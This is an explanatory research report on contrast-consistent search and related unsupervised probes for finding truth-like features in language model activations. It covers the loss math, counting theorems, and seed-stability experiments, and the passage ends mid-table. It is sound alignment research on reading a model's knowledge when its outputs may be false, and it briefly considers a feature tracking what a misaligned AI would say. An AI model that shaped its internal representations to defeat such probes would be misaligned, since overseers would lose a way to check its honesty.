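# How many truth-like features unsupervised probes find in language models

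## How unsupervised truth probes work and why the number of candidates matters

Language models sometimes produce false statements. A model may repeat a misconception because people often write it, or give an answer that human raters like but cannot check. An unsupervised truth probe is a small classifier meant to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity instead of its output. It is trained without labels for which statements are true. Researchers hope to use such probes on questions that people cannot answer, and therefore cannot label for an ordinary classifier.

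The best-known method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and CCS looks inside the model for a feature that obeys this rule. That feature may represent truth, or it may represent something else that obeys the rule, such as what most people would say. In this report, a truth-like feature is any feature that meets the consistency conditions expected of truth, whether or not it tracks truth. A candidate is a probe or feature that a method returns as possibly representing truth. Someone then has to choose among the candidates, and how hard that is depends on how many there are.

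### From a question to two vectors

CCS turns a question into a contrast pair, which is the question followed by each of two opposite answers. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two texts is true, but writing the pair does not require knowing which.

The model reads each text in pieces called tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The list has 1,024 numbers in UnifiedQA, a question-answering model from the original experiments, and 4,096 in GPT-J, a plain text predictor. CCS keeps the list for the last token, so each half of the pair becomes one vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. We call these vectors $\phi(x^+)$ for "Yes" and $\phi(x^-)$ for "No".

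A linear probe turns such a vector into a probability. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi(x) + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights $\theta$ form a vector, and the unit vector along $\theta$ is the probe's direction. The probe's output depends only on how far an activation lies along this direction. Fitting $\theta$ would be routine statistics with labeled examples, but CCS has to fit it without labels.

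### Removing the "Yes" and the "No"

The two halves of the pair differ in truth, but they also differ in their last word. The second difference is large and has the same form for every question, so a search over raw activations would probably find it first. Burns and colleagues therefore average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them, and they do the same separately for the "No" texts:

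$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-$$

They also rescale the vectors, which they regard as less essential.

For example, suppose that along one direction a final "Yes" adds 5 and a final "No" subtracts 5, while truth adds 1 and falsehood subtracts 1. "Are cats mammals? Yes" then scores 6, and the same question with "No" scores −6. For "Are cats reptiles?", the "Yes" text scores 4 and the "No" text scores −4. The sign of these raw scores depends only on whether the answer is "Yes" or "No". The "Yes" texts average 5 and the "No" texts average −5. Subtracting each group's average from its scores leaves +1 and −1 for the mammals pair and −1 and +1 for the reptiles pair, so a positive score now means the answer is true.

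This works because half of the correct answers in the example are "Yes". If all of them were "Yes", the averages would be 6 and −6, and the subtraction would remove truth along with everything else. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, but with real unlabeled questions nobody can check the balance. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) applies the same pipeline to Llama 3.1 models. It lists balanced training sets among the features of standard benchmarks that may make such methods look better than they are.

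### The loss, worked by hand

Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to make a penalty, the loss, as small as possible on average over all contrast pairs. The CCS loss for one pair has two terms. Writing $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the probabilities that the probe gives to the "Yes" and "No" texts:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

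The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. This term is not enough on its own, because a probe that outputs 0.5 for every input satisfies it. The confidence term, which is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is near zero, penalizes such a probe.

In the invented example, a probe with weight 2.2 and no constant gives the mammals pair $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.1$. The consistency term is $[0.9 - 0.9]^2 = 0$ and the confidence term is $0.1^2 = 0.01$, for a loss of 0.01. A probe that gives the same pair 0.9 and 0.8 rates both "cats are mammals" and its denial as probably true. Its consistency term is $[0.9 - 0.2]^2 = 0.49$ and its confidence term is $0.8^2 = 0.64$, for a loss of 1.13. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The best constant output is 0.4, with a loss of 0.20.

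To turn the probe into an answer, CCS averages the two estimates it has of the probability that "Yes" is correct:

$$\tilde p(q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p^+ + (1 - p^-)\right]$$

The answer is "Yes" if this average is above 0.5 and "No" if it is below. The consistent probe gets 0.9 and the inconsistent one gets $\tfrac12(0.9 + 0.2) = 0.55$, so the answer is "Yes" for both. A probe can therefore break the consistency rule badly and still give the correct answer, and this happens in practice. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested trained CCS probes on held-out questions and found that they often classified both halves of a pair as true, or both as false. Their loss on those questions was sometimes higher than the 0.20 of a constant guess, while their accuracy stayed high. Anyone counting truth-like features therefore has to decide whether to require low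 loss or high accuracy, since a probe can have one without the other.

The original experiments covered six models and ten datasets of yes/no or two-way questions, among them film reviews, news topics and common-sense reasoning. Averaged over five of the models (excluding T0, whose training data overlapped with the tests), CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly without using labels. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and a linear probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues trained each CCS probe ten times from random starting points and kept only the run with the lowest loss, so the procedure yields one probe per training set, however many good ones there may be.

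The confidence term in the loss may matter more to CCS's accuracy than the consistency term. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested the two terms separately on Llama-2-7b, using five datasets on which full CCS scores between 87% and 100%. With the confidence term alone, accuracy stayed between 81% and 100%. With the consistency term alone, it fell to between 60% and 70%, and blocking the always-0.5 solution by other means did not restore it. They explain that, for a given length of $\theta$, the probe can give confident answers only if the activations spread widely along its direction, so the confidence term favors directions of high variance. They also expect any yes/no property that flips between the two halves to satisfy the consistency rule, whether or not that property is truth. This evidence suggests that CCS is in large part a search for whatever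 varies most between "Yes" and "No" once the effect of the words themselves is removed, which in many datasets is truth.

### Why one bit has to come from outside

If the probe for the cats example had weight −2.2 instead of 2.2, every probability $p$ would become $1 - p$, and the probe would give 0.1 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.9 to "No". Its loss would still be 0.01, even though it would get every question wrong that the first probe got right.

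This holds for any probe whose probabilities sum to one on every pair. For inconsistent probes, the original loss distinguishes a probe from its negation because the confidence term rewards only probabilities near zero, not those near one, which has nothing to do with truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, corrected this by taking the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1 - p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ before squaring. With this symmetric version, a probe and its negation always have the same loss.

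| Probabilities ("Yes" text, "No" text) | Original loss | Symmetric loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.1, 0.9 (its negation) | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| 0.9, 0.8 | 1.13 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.1, 0.2 (its negation) | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |

CCS can split the questions into two groups, but it cannot determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the test set's correct answers and kept the better one. Canavan and colleagues still used labels for this step in 2026. The choice takes only one bit of information, but it affects how the results should be interpreted. No probe can score below 50% under this rule, and Roger found that untrained probes with random weights averaged about 75% on some easy datasets, which makes their accuracy a more informative baseline for CCS than 50%.

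A single labelled example may not reliably supply the one bit needed to tell which of a probe's two groups is the true one. If the probe separates the groups with 71% accuracy, one question with a known answer will identify the true group only 71% of the time. A majority vote over eleven such questions would do so about 93% of the time, assuming the probe's errors are independent.

Burns and colleagues sketched a way to tell which group is true without labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one is true and the other false, so the compound statement "both are true" must be false. The group where the probe puts that compound is therefore the false one. This method requires the model to represent such compounds properly, and they did not use it in their evaluations.

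### A simpler method, and a way to compare directions

Burns and colleagues also tried a method without a consistency term, called contrastive representation clustering by top principal component (CRC-TPC). It computes the difference $\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-)$ for each contrast pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, their top principal component. It then classifies each question by whether its difference falls above or below zero along that direction. The reasoning is that the halves of a pair are nearly identical apart from their truth, so most of the variation in the differences should come from truth. CRC-TPC scored 70.1%, about one point lower than CCS on the same models and data.

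CRC-TPC also cannot determine the sign of its direction. It finds the top component of a set of difference vectors $d_i$ using only the sum of the products $d_i d_i^\top$. Swapping the halves of a pair turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$, which leaves the product unchanged. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) states a lemma for a closely related method that the direction does not depend on which half of each pair is labelled "true", and that one overall sign has to come from labels. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the direction this method found in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B ranked a true statement above a false one 94% of the time, against 99% for a probe trained on labels. However, the method needs more help than CCS, because whoever writes its pairs, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", has to know which sentence is right.

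CCS and CRC-TPC sometimes give different results. Schouten and Bloem found that the two methods performed nearly equally on several datasets when they read the activations at the answer word. When they used the full stop after it instead, CRC-TPC dropped to 51% on a set of statements about cities, while the median CCS probe scored 98%.

Comparing the directions themselves calls for a measure of angle, and the usual one is cosine similarity:

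$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 when they are opposite. A CCS probe and its negation have a cosine similarity of −1, although they divide the data into the same two groups. Two directions picked at random in a space of $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of around $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.03 for UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions and under 0.02 for GPT-J's 4,096. A value of 0.4 is therefore strong evidence in these spaces that two directions have something in common, though in two dimensions it would mean only a loose relation.

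### Burns's case for a short list

CCS as published returns one probe, and nothing in the loss guarantees that it is the right one. Collin Burns, the paper's first author, took this up in December 2022. He was thinking about a future model, GPT-n, that knows things no human knows. Such a model would still have been trained to predict human text, so it would presumably represent what a human would say about a question as well as what it "believes" itself, and CCS might well find the first. He thought the problem solvable, on four hypotheses:

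1. GPT-n will consistently represent only a small number of truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find and list all of them with something like CCS.
3. One of the features on the list is whether the input is actually true.
4. Researchers can supply the few bits needed to pick it out, and can do so without labels.

He based the first hypothesis on which features help a model predict text. It helps to represent whether a statement is true and whether people would think so, but it rarely helps to represent whether Bill Gates in particular would think so, unless the prompt asks about him. For the second, he suggested finding one feature, then searching for another that also has low loss but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For the third, he imagined giving a model a series of questions that no human can answer, each followed by its correct answer. A good enough predictor should expect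 the next answer to be correct too, and for that it has to represent what is correct.

The fourth uses questions on which people hold no real opinion. Suppose the list has two entries, the human view and the model's own belief. On such questions, the human entry should be near 50/50 while the model's belief stays confident, and that difference identifies them. Ignorance alone isn't enough, because people can be confident and wrong. A third entry, what a misaligned AI would say, would be harder to rule out, and Burns offered only an outline for that case.

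He usually imagined 1 to 3 bits remaining once the features were listed, and thought that even 10 bits would probably not change much. A bit is one yes/no choice, so $k$ bits select one candidate out of $2^k$. One to three bits thus correspond to two to eight candidates, and ten bits to 1,024. Picking one out of $N$ candidates takes $\log_2 N$ bits, plus one more if the sign of the chosen direction still has to be chosen.

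The information needed to pick out one candidate grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which helps Burns's argument. A million candidates need about 20 bits and a billion about 30. In the best case, each trusted label halves the list, so thirty well-chosen questions could pick one candidate out of a billion. There are too many candidates for this approach only if their number is something like $2^{1000}$, which would take at least a thousand labels.

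The best case assumes that the candidates disagree on questions whose answers somebody knows. A feature that tracks what humans would say agrees with human labels everywhere, including where humans are wrong, so no number of these labels would rule it out. This is why Burns wanted to settle the last bits by means other than human labels, and why the kind of candidates matters as well as their number.

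Others doubted the first hypothesis from the start. Farquhar and colleagues expect the list to be long. They argue that internet text comes from people with different politics, cultures and superstitions, and that features representing what each group believes would help a model predict that text. Burns also argues from usefulness but reaches the opposite conclusion. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the CCS loss is compatible with arbitrary labelings of the questions. Roger's objection was based on experiments, which found more than twenty mutually orthogonal probes with similar accuracy.

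Researchers still use the idea of a list. Canavan and colleagues tried combining several predictors found without labels, hoping that at least one would be right, and report that this helps only in part. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 might contain little beyond a rough version of what a human would call true, so counts made on them bear only indirectly on GPT-n. Still, the dispute can be tested by counting how many candidates the methods return on actual models, whereas Burns based his estimate of 1 to 3 bits on intuition.

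## How many answers the consistency loss allows in theory

The CCS loss for a contrast pair depends only on the two probabilities that the probe gives to its halves, not on whether the probe based them on truth, popular opinion or the length of the question. There are $2^N$ ways to answer $N$ yes/no questions, or 1,024 for ten questions and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. Farquhar and colleagues prove that for each of these ways, some probe gives those answers and has the lowest possible loss.

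### A perfect probe for every labeling

Take any rule $h$ that assigns each question $q$ a 1 for "Yes" or a 0 for "No". The rule could be the truth, or it could be a coin toss. Now define a probe that gives the "Yes" text the probability $p^+ = h(q)$ and the "No" text the probability $p^- = 1 - h(q)$. The proof consists of putting these values into the formulas:

1. The consistency term is $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = [h - h]^2 = 0$.
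2. One of $h$ and $1 - h$ is always 0, so the confidence term is $0^2 = 0$.
3. Both terms are squares and cannot be negative, so no probe can have a lower loss.
4. The probe's answer comes from the average $\tfrac12[h + (1 - (1 - h))] = h$, which is the labeling we started with.

If the coin lands on "No" for "Are cats mammals?", this probe assigns probability 0 to the "Yes" text and 1 to the "No" text, and its loss is zero. A real CCS probe ends in a sigmoid, which never outputs exactly 0 or 1 but can get arbitrarily close. Probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999 give a loss of 0.000001.

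Trained probes are rarely perfect, and a second theorem shows that truth has no advantage among imperfect probes under the symmetric version of the loss. For any probe $p$ and any labeling $g$, there is a new probe that answers according to $g$ everywhere and has the same loss as $p$ on every question. The new probe keeps both of $p$'s probabilities where $p$ already agrees with $g$, and replaces each with one minus its value where $p$ disagrees.

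Here is an invented example with three questions, where $g$ is "Yes, Yes, No":

| Question | Original probe | Answer | Symmetric loss | New probe | Answer | Symmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.2 | Yes | 0.02 | 0.9, 0.2 | Yes | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.6 | No | 0.10 | 0.7, 0.4 | Yes | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.1 | Yes | 0.02 | 0.2, 0.9 | No | 0.02 |

Replacing $p^+$ with $1 - p^+$ and $p^-$ with $1 - p^-$ changes only the sign of $p^+ + p^- - 1$, so the consistency term, which is the square of that sum, stays the same. The symmetric confidence term also stays the same, because it uses the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1 - p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, and the replacement only reorders these four numbers. The average that determines the answer changes from $\tilde p$ to $1 - \tilde p$, so the answer flips unless the average was exactly 0.5.

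Negating a probe flips all its answers at once, so CCS needs one bit of outside information to determine which set of answers is correct. If the form of the probe is unrestricted, each answer can be flipped separately, and CCS needs $N$ bits, one for each question.

Adding more rules of logic to the loss would rule out only some labelings. Requiring "A and B" to be true exactly when A and B are both true would settle the overall sign. But any assignment of true and false to $N$ unrelated statements extends to all their combinations without contradiction, so extra rules remove further labelings only where the statements are logically related. Farquhar and colleagues add that the beliefs of a person whom the model simulates may satisfy such rules just as well as the model's own knowledge.

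### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems show that certain probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the type of probe CCS uses may not be able to represent them, and that training may not find them. A probe for a coin-toss labeling would have to be much more complex than a linear probe, because it has to recognize each question separately, like a lookup table. A linear probe has only one weight per dimension of the model's activations, plus a constant.

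In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue that the burden of proof lies with those who expect linear probes to find knowledge and few other things, since nobody has shown that they should. If CCS works, they write, the reason must be its inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training to one solution among many that fit equally well. These biases depend on the probe's form, the optimizer, the model and the prompt. Both theorems are algebraic, so they hold for current models as well as those of 2023. Whether the biases favor truth is an empirical question, and the recent evidence is not encouraging. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tried a range of methods on three realistic challenges, and none did reliably well on all of them.

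### When a linear probe can express a labeling

In one of the prompt experiments, the researchers added "Banana" to both halves of some pairs and "Shed" to both halves of the others. Some trained probes then answered according to the added word. In a discussion under the post, a reader found this puzzling because a probe that detects "Banana" gives both halves of a pair the same probability, so it should have a high loss.

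The answer was that the probe detects a combination of two facts. Let $a$ be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and let $b$ be 1 for a "Yes" text and −1 for a "No" text. To answer "Yes" to the banana questions and "No" to the shed questions while staying consistent, the probe needs a score with the sign of the product $ab$:

| Text | $a$ | $b$ | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", Banana | 1 | 1 | positive |
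| "No", Banana | 1 | −1 | negative |
| "Yes", Shed | −1 | 1 | negative |
| "No", Shed | −1 | −1 | positive |

No weighted sum $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ has these signs. The scores of the first and last rows add up to $2c$, which would have to be positive, but the scores of the middle two rows also add up to $2c$, which would have to be negative. A linear probe can produce these signs only if the model also represents $ab$, the "exclusive or" of the two facts, along its own direction. According to the reply, language models do this, perhaps because $a$, $b$ and $ab$ together give later layers access to every yes/no function of the two facts. Subtracting the separate averages of the "Yes" and "No" texts removes $b$ but not $ab$.

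Truth has the same form as the other features that satisfy the consistency loss, because a text is true when its last word matches the correct answer. A linear probe can therefore find truth, or any of these other features, if the model already combines the relevant property with the answer word.

### Eight directions from three facts

A reader of Burns's proposal for a short list used a hypothetical model to work out how many labelings linear probes could find in the worst case. Suppose that the model gives each fact its own dimension. It represents a true statement of the fact as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that dimension and zeros elsewhere, and represents the denial with a −1 in place of the 1.

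With three dimensions, let the facts be that cats are mammals, that Paris is in France and that iron is a metal. The true statements have the activations $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and the denials have the opposite vectors. Now take any direction whose entries are all 1 or −1, leaving its length aside. Its product with each activation is 1 or −1, and the statement and its denial always get opposite values:

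| Direction | Cats are mammals | Paris is in France | Iron is a metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1, 1)$ | true | true | true |
| $(1, 1, -1)$ | true | true | false |
| $(1, -1, 1)$ | true | false | true |
| $(-1, 1, 1)$ | false | true | true |

The four opposite directions reverse these answers, giving eight directions in total. Multiplying any of the eight by 2.2 gives a probe that assigns a probability of 0.9 to one member of each pair and 0.1 to the other, with a loss of 0.01. A larger multiplier brings the loss closer to zero. Only the first direction is right about all three facts, but all eight have the same loss when scaled equally.

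In $d$ dimensions there are $2^d$ such directions, which for UnifiedQA would be $2^{1024}$.

The reader considered this exact encoding unlikely. A real network might instead give a dimension to each group of facts, such as those that Democrats believe and Republicans do not. When it later learned to use truth, it could combine these dimensions with the right signs instead of building a new one. This version is harder to dismiss, and more data of the same kind would not narrow down the directions. If three hundred questions fell into three such groups, the eight directions would still be equally good, however many questions each group held. The reader thought the number of truth-like directions in real models was probably two raised to a power in the hundreds, and called a few thousand the optimistic figure.

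Even so, the reader did not think a long list would make the approach unworkable, and proposed a check that doesn't require one. The check tests a doubtful input by training the most consistent predictor possible that separates it from obviously good inputs. If that predictor is highly consistent, there is a coherent view on which the input is bad, and the check flags it. This would cause false alarms wherever humans are wrongly suspicious, but it should not miss an input that the model itself represents as bad. However, the first theorem shows that a perfectly consistent predictor always exists if predictors are unrestricted. The check would then flag everything, so it needs some way other than consistency to exclude arbitrary predictors.

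### Directions and the features a model computes

Another reader objected that the number of features cannot grow exponentially with the dimension $d$, because a model can store only a limited amount of information. The reader argued that the number of features grows at most in proportion to the number of parameters. Each layer's weight matrices have on the order of $d^2$ parameters, and the best number of layers grows roughly with $\log d$, so the limit would be of order $d^2 \log d$.

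If each of UnifiedQA's 11 billion parameters could account for one feature, picking out one of those features would take about 33 bits, compared with 1,024 bits for the one-hot directions.

The first reader replied that the limit does not apply to truth-like features as the construction defines them. There, a truth-like feature is any direction with a low CCS loss, and the model does not have to compute anything separately for each one. The three-fact model computes three numbers, but eight directions give consistent answers based on them. Both readers seem right about what they were counting, but CCS as it stands searches over directions, so the larger number matters for it. Requiring a direction to match something the model computes might shorten the list considerably, but the first reader did not know what conditions would ensure such a match.

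Farquhar and colleagues also expect many features in the narrower sense. They think a capable model could represent very large numbers of other agents and their beliefs through superposition, storing more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. They acknowledge that they have no solid empirical evidence that there are more than a few such features.

### Counting what linear probes can reach

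The one-hot vectors are a special case, and a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 covers a more general one. To apply it, note that a CCS probe answers "Yes" when $p^+$ is greater than $p^-$. Since the sigmoid always increases, this happens exactly when

$$\theta \cdot \left[\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-)\right] > 0$$

The constant $b$ cancels, so each pair contributes one point, the difference between its halves. The probe's answer depends on which side of a flat surface through the origin that point is on. Linear probes can therefore produce as many labelings as there are ways for such surfaces to divide the points.

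Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out the problem for points in general position, meaning that any set of $D$ or fewer points in $D$ dimensions is linearly independent. The solution adds one point at a time. Every division of the first $N$ points remains possible, with the new point on at least one side. The new point can go on either side only if a surface making that division can pass through it, and requiring a surface to pass through a given point uses up one dimension. If $C(N, D)$ is the number of possible labelings, then

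$$C(N+1, D) = C(N, D) + C(N, D-1), \qquad C(N, D) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{D-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

Nine pairs allow 74 labelings in three dimensions and 18 in two, so ten pairs in three dimensions allow $74 + 18 = 92$. The formula also gives $2(1 + 9 + 36) = 92$.

| Pairs | All labelings | Possible in 3 dimensions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 92 | 9% |
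| 20 | 1,048,576 | 382 | 0.04% |

When there are no more pairs than dimensions, a linear probe can produce every labeling of the pairs. Subtracting the averages rules out answering "Yes" to everything or "No" to everything, because the differences then sum to zero and cannot all lie on the same side. For $N$ pairs, that leaves $2^N - 2$ labelings. A linear probe on a thousand pairs from UnifiedQA could therefore give almost any set of answers, including random ones.

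Low loss is a stricter condition, since the probe has to fit two points per pair, placing them confidently on opposite sides. It is certain to be able to do this for every possible set of answers only when there are at most about half as many pairs as dimensions. That still allows 512 pairs for UnifiedQA and 2,048 for GPT-J, provided that the activations are otherwise linearly independent. On a dataset of that size, a low training loss is almost no evidence that a probe has found anything truth-like.

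Roger's experiments are consistent with this. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, he attributes the high losses on held-out questions to severe overfitting, meaning that the probes had fit chance features of their training pairs. His probes already had a mild penalty on large weights, and removing it made the held-out loss much worse and lowered accuracy somewhat. He recommends more data or a stronger penalty. Such a penalty discourages probes from fitting labelings that rely on tiny differences between activations, an effect that Cover's count does not include.

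More data makes a random labeling very hard to fit. With twice as many pairs as dimensions, a linear probe can fit half of all labelings, and with more pairs that share falls quickly. But the number of labelings it can fit keeps rising. In 1,024 dimensions, Cover's formula allows about $2^{4800}$ labelings of 10,240 pairs and about $2^{11600}$ of a million pairs. More flexible probes can fit even more. Kowalczyk, in *Counting function theorem for multi-layer networks*, derives a maximum capacity of two input patterns per weight, so a probe with a hundred times as many weights could fit up to a hundred times as many points.

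These figures are upper bounds. Points that are not in general position allow fewer divisions, and activations for related questions are unlikely to be scattered so freely. Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2020) note in *Counting the learnable functions of geometrically structured data* that Cover's approach has proved hard to extend to data with this kind of structure. Many of the labelings in the count would also have a high loss, and training may never reach most of the rest. Theory therefore allows anything from a handful of candidates to so many that it would take thousands of bits to specify one, and only experiments on real models can narrow that range.

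## Training the same probe from different random seeds

The easiest experiment of this kind is to train the same probe again with a different random seed. CCS starts from random weights, which the seed determines, and adjusts them step by step to lower the loss. If many very different probes have a low loss, runs with different seeds should often end at different probes. If the runs keep ending at the same probe, either few probes have a low loss or training strongly favors one of them.

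Two runs can differ in accuracy, in direction, or in their answers to individual questions. Two probes that each get 60 out of 100 questions right might agree on all 100 or on only 20. Two probes whose directions are far apart can still give identical answers if they differ only in how they weight dimensions along which the activations hardly vary. Most seed studies have compared accuracies or directions, and few have compared individual answers.

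### Ten runs in roughly the same direction

In March 2023, Roger trained CCS ten times on each dataset where a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. He changed only the seed between runs and computed the cosine similarities between the ten directions for each dataset. Where CCS was also accurate (UnifiedQA and GPT-J's results on film reviews), the runs always found roughly the same direction. He added that a cosine similarity of 0.4 is already quite big in spaces of 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions.

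If we choose coordinates so that one unit vector lies along the first axis, its cosine similarity with a second, random unit vector is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/d$. A typical cosine therefore has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 1,024 dimensions, a cosine of 0.4 is about thirteen times this value, and the chance that two random directions reach it is around $10^{-40}$.

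This shows that the runs did not end in unrelated directions, but they may not have found the same one. Training pulls probes toward directions along which the activations vary a lot, and there may be only a few of these. If every run ended at a random direction within the same ten-dimensional subspace, the typical cosine would be $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32. A typical value of 0.4 corresponds to about six dimensions. Similarities near 0.4 would therefore still be consistent with several distinct features, and only values close to 1 would show that the runs had found the same direction.

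Cosine similarity can also make probes look more different than they are. In directions where the activations don't vary, changing a probe's weights doesn't affect the loss, so part of the random initialization can remain after training. Suppose two probes each have a weight of 2 along the truth direction and a leftover random part of length 1. The leftover parts are nearly orthogonal, so the cosine similarity is about $4/5 = 0.8$, even though the probes give the same answers.

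### How well probes do without training

Roger's untrained probes, which averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, are CCS probes at their starting points, with weights drawn at random and scaled to length 1. Trained CCS probes did better than he would expect from lucky random probes.

Random probes would average exactly 50% without the rule that keeps the better of a probe's two readings, because each probe is as likely as its negation. But this rule explains little of the rise to 75%. A typical test set in the original experiments had 400 questions. Guessing on all of them and keeping the better reading would give an average of only 52%, so the rest of the rise has to come from the activations.

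A simple model shows how prominent truth must be for this to happen. Suppose that truth shifts the difference between the two halves of a pair by $+a$ or $-a$ along one direction, and that the remaining variation is bell-shaped and spread over many other directions, with total variance $s^2$. A random probe then has an average accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{a}{s}\right)$$

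This equals 75% when $a = s$, meaning truth contributes as much variance as everything else combined. Real activations don't fit this model exactly, but it suggests that truth, or something closely correlated with it, dominates the differences on the easy datasets.

Burns drew a similar conclusion in his reply to Roger's post, taking the result as a bit more evidence that accurate directions can be quite prominent. He wasn't surprised by it for UnifiedQA, which was trained to answer questions, or for the easiest datasets, but he doubted it would hold for most models and datasets. He also disputed Roger's description of CCS as better than random "but not by a huge margin", since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors fivefold, from 25% to 5%. He agreed that future work should use random probes as a baseline.

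Later results support Burns's doubt about random probes but show a much smaller advantage for CCS. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) used five datasets without restricting them to easy ones. They took activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the question, and its decoder, which writes the answer. They also used DeBERTa, which is trained to fill in missing words, and GPT-Neo, a text predictor. Random probes averaged 64% accuracy and CCS averaged 71%, so training reduced the error rate from 36% to 29%, a factor of about 1.25.

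A complementary control trains the probe as usual but randomizes the language model's weights. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes such a test on Llama-3.1-8B, with probes trained on labeled statements about animals. The test measures AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. All four types of probe reached 1.0 with the model's real weights, but only 0.50 to 0.58 with random weights. Since even a random probe can find a good deal in a trained model, this result indicates that the structure comes from the model's training.

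### Seeds can agree on a poor probe

Fry and colleagues also put numbers on how closely seeds agree. They trained 20 CCS probes and averaged the cosine similarities between them. They also compared the CCS probes with a probe trained on labels:

| Activations | Cosine between CCS seeds | Cosine with labeled probe | CCS accuracy | Random-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 0.84 | 0.26 | 69% | 64% |
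| UnifiedQA decoder | 0.88 | 0.60 | 83% | 63% |
| DeBERTa | 0.86 | 0.46 | 77% | 73% |
| GPT-Neo | 0.53 | 0.13 | 55% | 56% |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.36 | 71% | 64% |

Random vectors had an average cosine of 0.022 with the CCS probes. Signed cosines would average close to zero, so these figures are presumably absolute values, and a probe and its negation would count as the same direction.

Probes trained from different seeds can agree without finding truth. In the GPT-Neo row, the probes had a similarity of 0.53, more than twenty times the value for random vectors, yet CCS did slightly worse than untrained probes. Whatever the trained probes shared evidently had little to do with truth. On UnifiedQA's encoder, the probes agreed closely, but their shared direction was still far from the one found using labels.

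Changing the method moves the direction much more than changing the seed. CRC-TPC, which takes the top principal component of the pair differences, averaged 73% accuracy, slightly more than CCS, but its directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with those of CCS. On DeBERTa, CRC-TPC scored 86%, nine points more than CCS, and the similarity was 0.07. Rerunning only CCS on DeBERTa would have shown one stable direction and missed the more accurate one, which is almost at right angles to it.

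According to Fry and colleagues, the CCS runs converge on directions that separate the two halves of each pair widely while keeping the midpoints of the pairs close together. If a midpoint lies far from zero, the sigmoid pushes both halves toward the same extreme, and their probabilities no longer sum to one. Fry and colleagues wrote a new loss containing only the separation and the midpoint spread, with a setting for the balance between them. When they tuned this setting to imitate CCS, the directions had an average similarity of 0.63 with those from CCS. When they used labels to tune it for accuracy instead, accuracy rose to 76% and the similarity fell to 0.38. The direction CCS finds therefore depends partly on how its loss balances the two quantities, and a different balance can be more accurate.

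### Thirty seeds on nine datasets

Schouten and Bloem ran the largest of these tests in terms of datasets. In November 2025 they reported results for 30 seeds on nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, a model from 2023. They read the activations either at the answer word or at the full stop after it, and compared the accuracy of the runs. The following figures, for six of the datasets, come from their table of minimum, median and maximum accuracies:

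| Dataset | Answer word: min / median / max | Full stop: min / median / max |
|---|---|---|
| cities (which country a city is in) | 99 / 99 / 99 | 98 / 98 / 99 |
| amazon (product reviews) | 94 / 94 / 94 | 92 / 93 / 93 |
| ent_bank (science statements) | 84 / 86 / 87 | 48 / 93 / 94 |
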